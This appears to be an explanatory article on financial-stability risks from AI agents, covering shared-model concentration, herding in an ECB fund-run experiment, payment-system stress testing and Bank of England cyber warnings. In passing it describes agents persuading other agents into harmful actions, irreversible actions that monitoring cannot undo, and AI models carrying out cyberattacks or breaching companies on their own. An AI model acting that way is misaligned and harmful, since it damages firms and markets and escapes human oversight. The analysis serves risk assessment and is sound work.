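Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting in advance how much firms depend on any single model. In the example, a regulator could have half the agents switch to a second model that is just as likely to have a serious flaw. If the two flaws are independent, there are now two possible losses of £5 billion each instead of one of £10 billion.

The expected shortfall at 99% is still £1.1 billion, because the losses are half as large and twice as frequent. At 99.9%, it falls from £10 billion to about £5 billion. The switch is worthwhile if one £10 billion loss does more harm than two £5 billion losses in different years, which is likely when losses force firms to sell, as in the gilt crisis. It would be less useful if the second model were much worse than the first, or if both models made the same mistake because their developers had trained them on the same data.

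The paper also makes a stronger claim, that monitoring an agent can't reduce the risk of irreversible harm. A bank can hold capital against a bad loan because later profits can make up for the loss, but some actions an agent might take can't be undone in any similar way. However, the result assumes that a reviewer can't stop an irreversible action. That assumption wouldn't hold at a bank that made its agents wait ten minutes before any large payment became final, though those payments would be slower.

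### Agents that react to each other

Nagaraj and Lee show that if agents defer to one another more when markets are under stress, they start to act alike even without a shared model or a shared shock. Using more varied models doesn't solve this, because the agents are copying each other's behaviour.

A fault can also spread from agent to agent. If each faulty agent is connected to five others and has a 15% chance of passing the fault to each, it infects 0.75 others on average. This average works like r in the gilt market, so one initial fault eventually affects about 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 agents.

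But agents also read each other's messages, and a faulty one might persuade others to do something harmful. If four agents read its messages and each has a 10% chance of being persuaded, the average number of agents that each faulty agent affects rises to 1.15. That is above one, so the outbreak can keep growing until it runs out of agents to reach. Cutting technical connections won't contain the outbreak if messages alone can push the average above one.

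### A simulated run on a fund

*Ex Machina*, an ECB working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), studies AI agents playing investors in a mutual fund. Each agent decides whether to redeem its shares or stay invested. Redeeming gives a small but certain return, while staying may earn more but gives nothing if the fund fails.

Whether an investor should redeem depends on the state of the economy and on what the other investors do. If the economy is bad enough, the fund fails whatever investors do. If it is good enough, the fund survives even if everyone redeems, so nobody has a reason to redeem. In between, the fund survives if everyone stays and fails if everyone redeems, so investors' expectations about each other can be self-fulfilling, as in a bank run.

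The researchers tried two kinds of AI. One was Q-learning, which learns by trial and error and stands in for the reinforcement learning common in algorithmic trading. The other was large language models, which received a description of the situation and reasoned about what to do. Their summary, *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), compares the results:

| State of the economy | Q-learning investors | Language-model investors |
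|---|---|---|
| Strong, no reason to redeem | All redeem | None redeem |
| Intermediate, two possible outcomes | Redeem together | Some redeem and some stay |
| Intermediate, each with a private hint about the economy | No response to the hints | Act alike |

The Q-learning investors panicked because of how they learned. A Q-learning program keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth and adjusts it after each try:

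new estimate = old estimate + a × (latest payoff − old estimate)

Here a sets how strongly the program reacts to the latest result. Suppose redeeming always pays 1, while staying pays 1.2 nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise. Staying is better because it pays 1.08 on average. But if a is 0.2 and the program has correctly learned the value of 1.08, a single default cuts its estimate to 0.86, and it starts redeeming. To prefer staying again, it would have to try staying three more times and succeed each time, which may take a very long time if it rarely experiments. Anand and colleagues call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and then avoids cold ones too.

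The language models didn't learn from past payoffs, so defaults didn't make them more cautious. In the intermediate range, identical copies with identical instructions made different predictions about what the others would do. Economic theory allows both outcomes there and the prompt favoured neither, so each copy seems to have settled on one of two equally reasonable answers.

Copies of one model didn't always act alike, which is partly reassuring for anyone worried about shared models. But they did act alike when the answer was clear, and when each copy received its own slightly inaccurate information about the economy. The second case may be closer to a real market, because real investors usually have some private information.

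### From the game to real markets

The experiment is good evidence that the type of AI can change the outcome even when the agents have the same goal and operate in the same economy. It doesn't show how likely a run is. The agents make a single decision, whether to redeem or stay, and they are fully autonomous, so no risk manager can overrule them. The Q-learning result also depends on the agents having experienced defaults while learning. A firm could train its program differently or test it for panic redemptions before letting it trade.

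To explain the language-model investors' behaviour, Anand and colleagues had another language model read the investors' written reasoning and identify what each one believed about the others. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what determined its answer, so this explanation is less certain than the redemptions themselves.

Other research is less reassuring about language models. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* cites recent work in which trading agents built on them reproduced and amplified herding, which can make flash crashes worse. Both findings may be right, because every copy of a trading agent can see the same fall in prices as others sell, while the investors in the fund game had no such signal of what the others would do.

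Anand and colleagues suggest that markets may need circuit breakers, which pause trading or withdrawals during a panic. They could help with either kind of agent, so a regulator wouldn't have to know which was causing the trouble.

### Testing the copies together

Agents acting at the same time could also disrupt payments. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has asked for further work on agents in both payments and markets. In a real-time gross settlement system, like the one the Bank runs, banks pay each other one transaction at a time and each payment is final. Banks use incoming payments to fund their own, so if several large banks stop paying, others may soon have to stop too.

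An analyst could study simultaneous reactions among AI agents by combining three methods from nuclear and AI safety. Suppose ten large banks each let an agent decide when to send payments. In a hazard analysis, the analyst would identify when holding back a payment could do harm. For example, several agents might hold back payments after a false report that another bank is in trouble.

Next, the analyst tests one agent on 1,000 false reports and finds that it stops paying after 50 of them, or 5%. Finally, a model of the whole payment system shows that payments seize up if at least four of the ten banks stop. With one false report a year, the result is:

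| How the ten agents behave | Chance of a seizure after a false report | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Each reacts independently | about 1 in 970 | 970 years |
| All react the same way | 1 in 20 | 20 years |

Testing a single agent can't show which row is right, just as testing each safeguard separately couldn't reveal the flood. Copies of the same model sometimes disagreed in the fund experiment, so it would be a mistake to assume the worst just because all ten banks use the same model.

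The analyst could instead give each false report to ten copies at once, using each bank's own instructions and data, and count how often at least four stop. If that happened 12 times in 1,000, the estimate would be one seizure in about 83 years, with a 95% range from about 50 to 160. This measures the dependence directly, which is rarely possible with banks or reactors. But the estimate covers only the kinds of false report the tester thought to include, and the banks would have to agree to share their agents' instructions with the tester.

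### MPs ask for an AI stress test

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused UK regulators of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. It said the Bank of England and the FCA must conduct AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for AI-driven market shocks.

Breeden rejected the accusation in her April letter but agreed that stress tests were valuable. She wrote that the Bank was already analysing scenarios for how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and markets, so that its existing stress tests would cover a wide enough range of outcomes. It was also adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests, and working with other countries' authorities to simulate when trading agents might herd. The simulation work could also explore whether giving the agents different objectives would help.

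These projects deal with different dangers. A supervisor can examine a crash in AI companies' shares with an ordinary stress test. Herding by agents is harder to test because the price falls depend on what the agents do, and past crises contain no record of that. Simulation is a sensible way to start, but its results will depend on whether the simulated agents behave like the ones firms use.

By July, the Bank was paying more attention to cyberattacks. In a letter to the committee, Bailey (2026) wrote that advanced AI models could plan and carry out attacks on their own in test environments. He cautioned that this didn't prove they could reliably break into well-defended real targets, but said the Bank couldn't assume the remaining limits would last. He expected the Bank's system-wide cyber stress tests to put more weight on disruption that hits many firms at once or spreads through shared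 technology suppliers.

Bailey also described a risk that exists even without an attacker. AI is finding software flaws so quickly that firms may have to install many more fixes, and each fix can cause an outage. Anthropic claimed that one of its models had found 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software by 22 May. If each urgent fix has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an outage, a bank that installs 100 a year has about a 10% chance of at least one outage, and a bank that installs 500 has a 39% chance. If a supplier sends the same faulty fix to many banks, they may all have outages at the same time.

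*Cyber-Financial Contagion* (2026) simulates what could follow when attackers compromise an AI supplier. In one run, about 40% of the banks were seriously impaired by the fourth day, and some of their losses spread to other banks through interbank loans. Few banks defaulted. The simulation uses synthetic data, so the 40% is not a forecast for any real banking system. It is meant to find the suppliers whose failure would do the most damage, but a ranking based on invented links between banks and suppliers would need to be checked against real links.

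SiliconANGLE's *Bank of England governor warns of AI-related financial system risks* (2026) reports that Bailey took his concerns to G20 finance ministers in August as chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Bank of England Governor Warns of AI-Driven Financial System Risks* (2026) links the warning to incidents in which autonomous AI agents breached companies.

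Some of the preparations Bailey proposed in July would be useful whatever the probability of an attack. One was a stand-in facility to provide a minimum level of service while a firm's main systems were down. Another was the ability to rebuild systems from scratch in an isolated environment. Both protect against failures from causes nobody has thought of, as long as the backup doesn't depend on the same supplier or software as the system it replaces.

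Neither letter commits the Bank to the separate AI stress test that MPs requested. Adding AI to existing tests has advantages, since firms already know how to run them and a bank's losses don't depend on whether a human or an agent started the selling. But separate tests may miss combinations of shocks. In the teaching slides *Artificial Intelligence*, Danielsson (2026) lists correlated positions from shared models, cheaper and more powerful cyberattacks, and a fall in AI shares bought with debt among the main concerns. A bank might survive any one of these but fail if its AI supplier went offline while the bank was trying to meet collateral calls after a crash. A cyber test that begins in calm markets wouldn't reveal that, and neither would a market test that assumes all the computers work.
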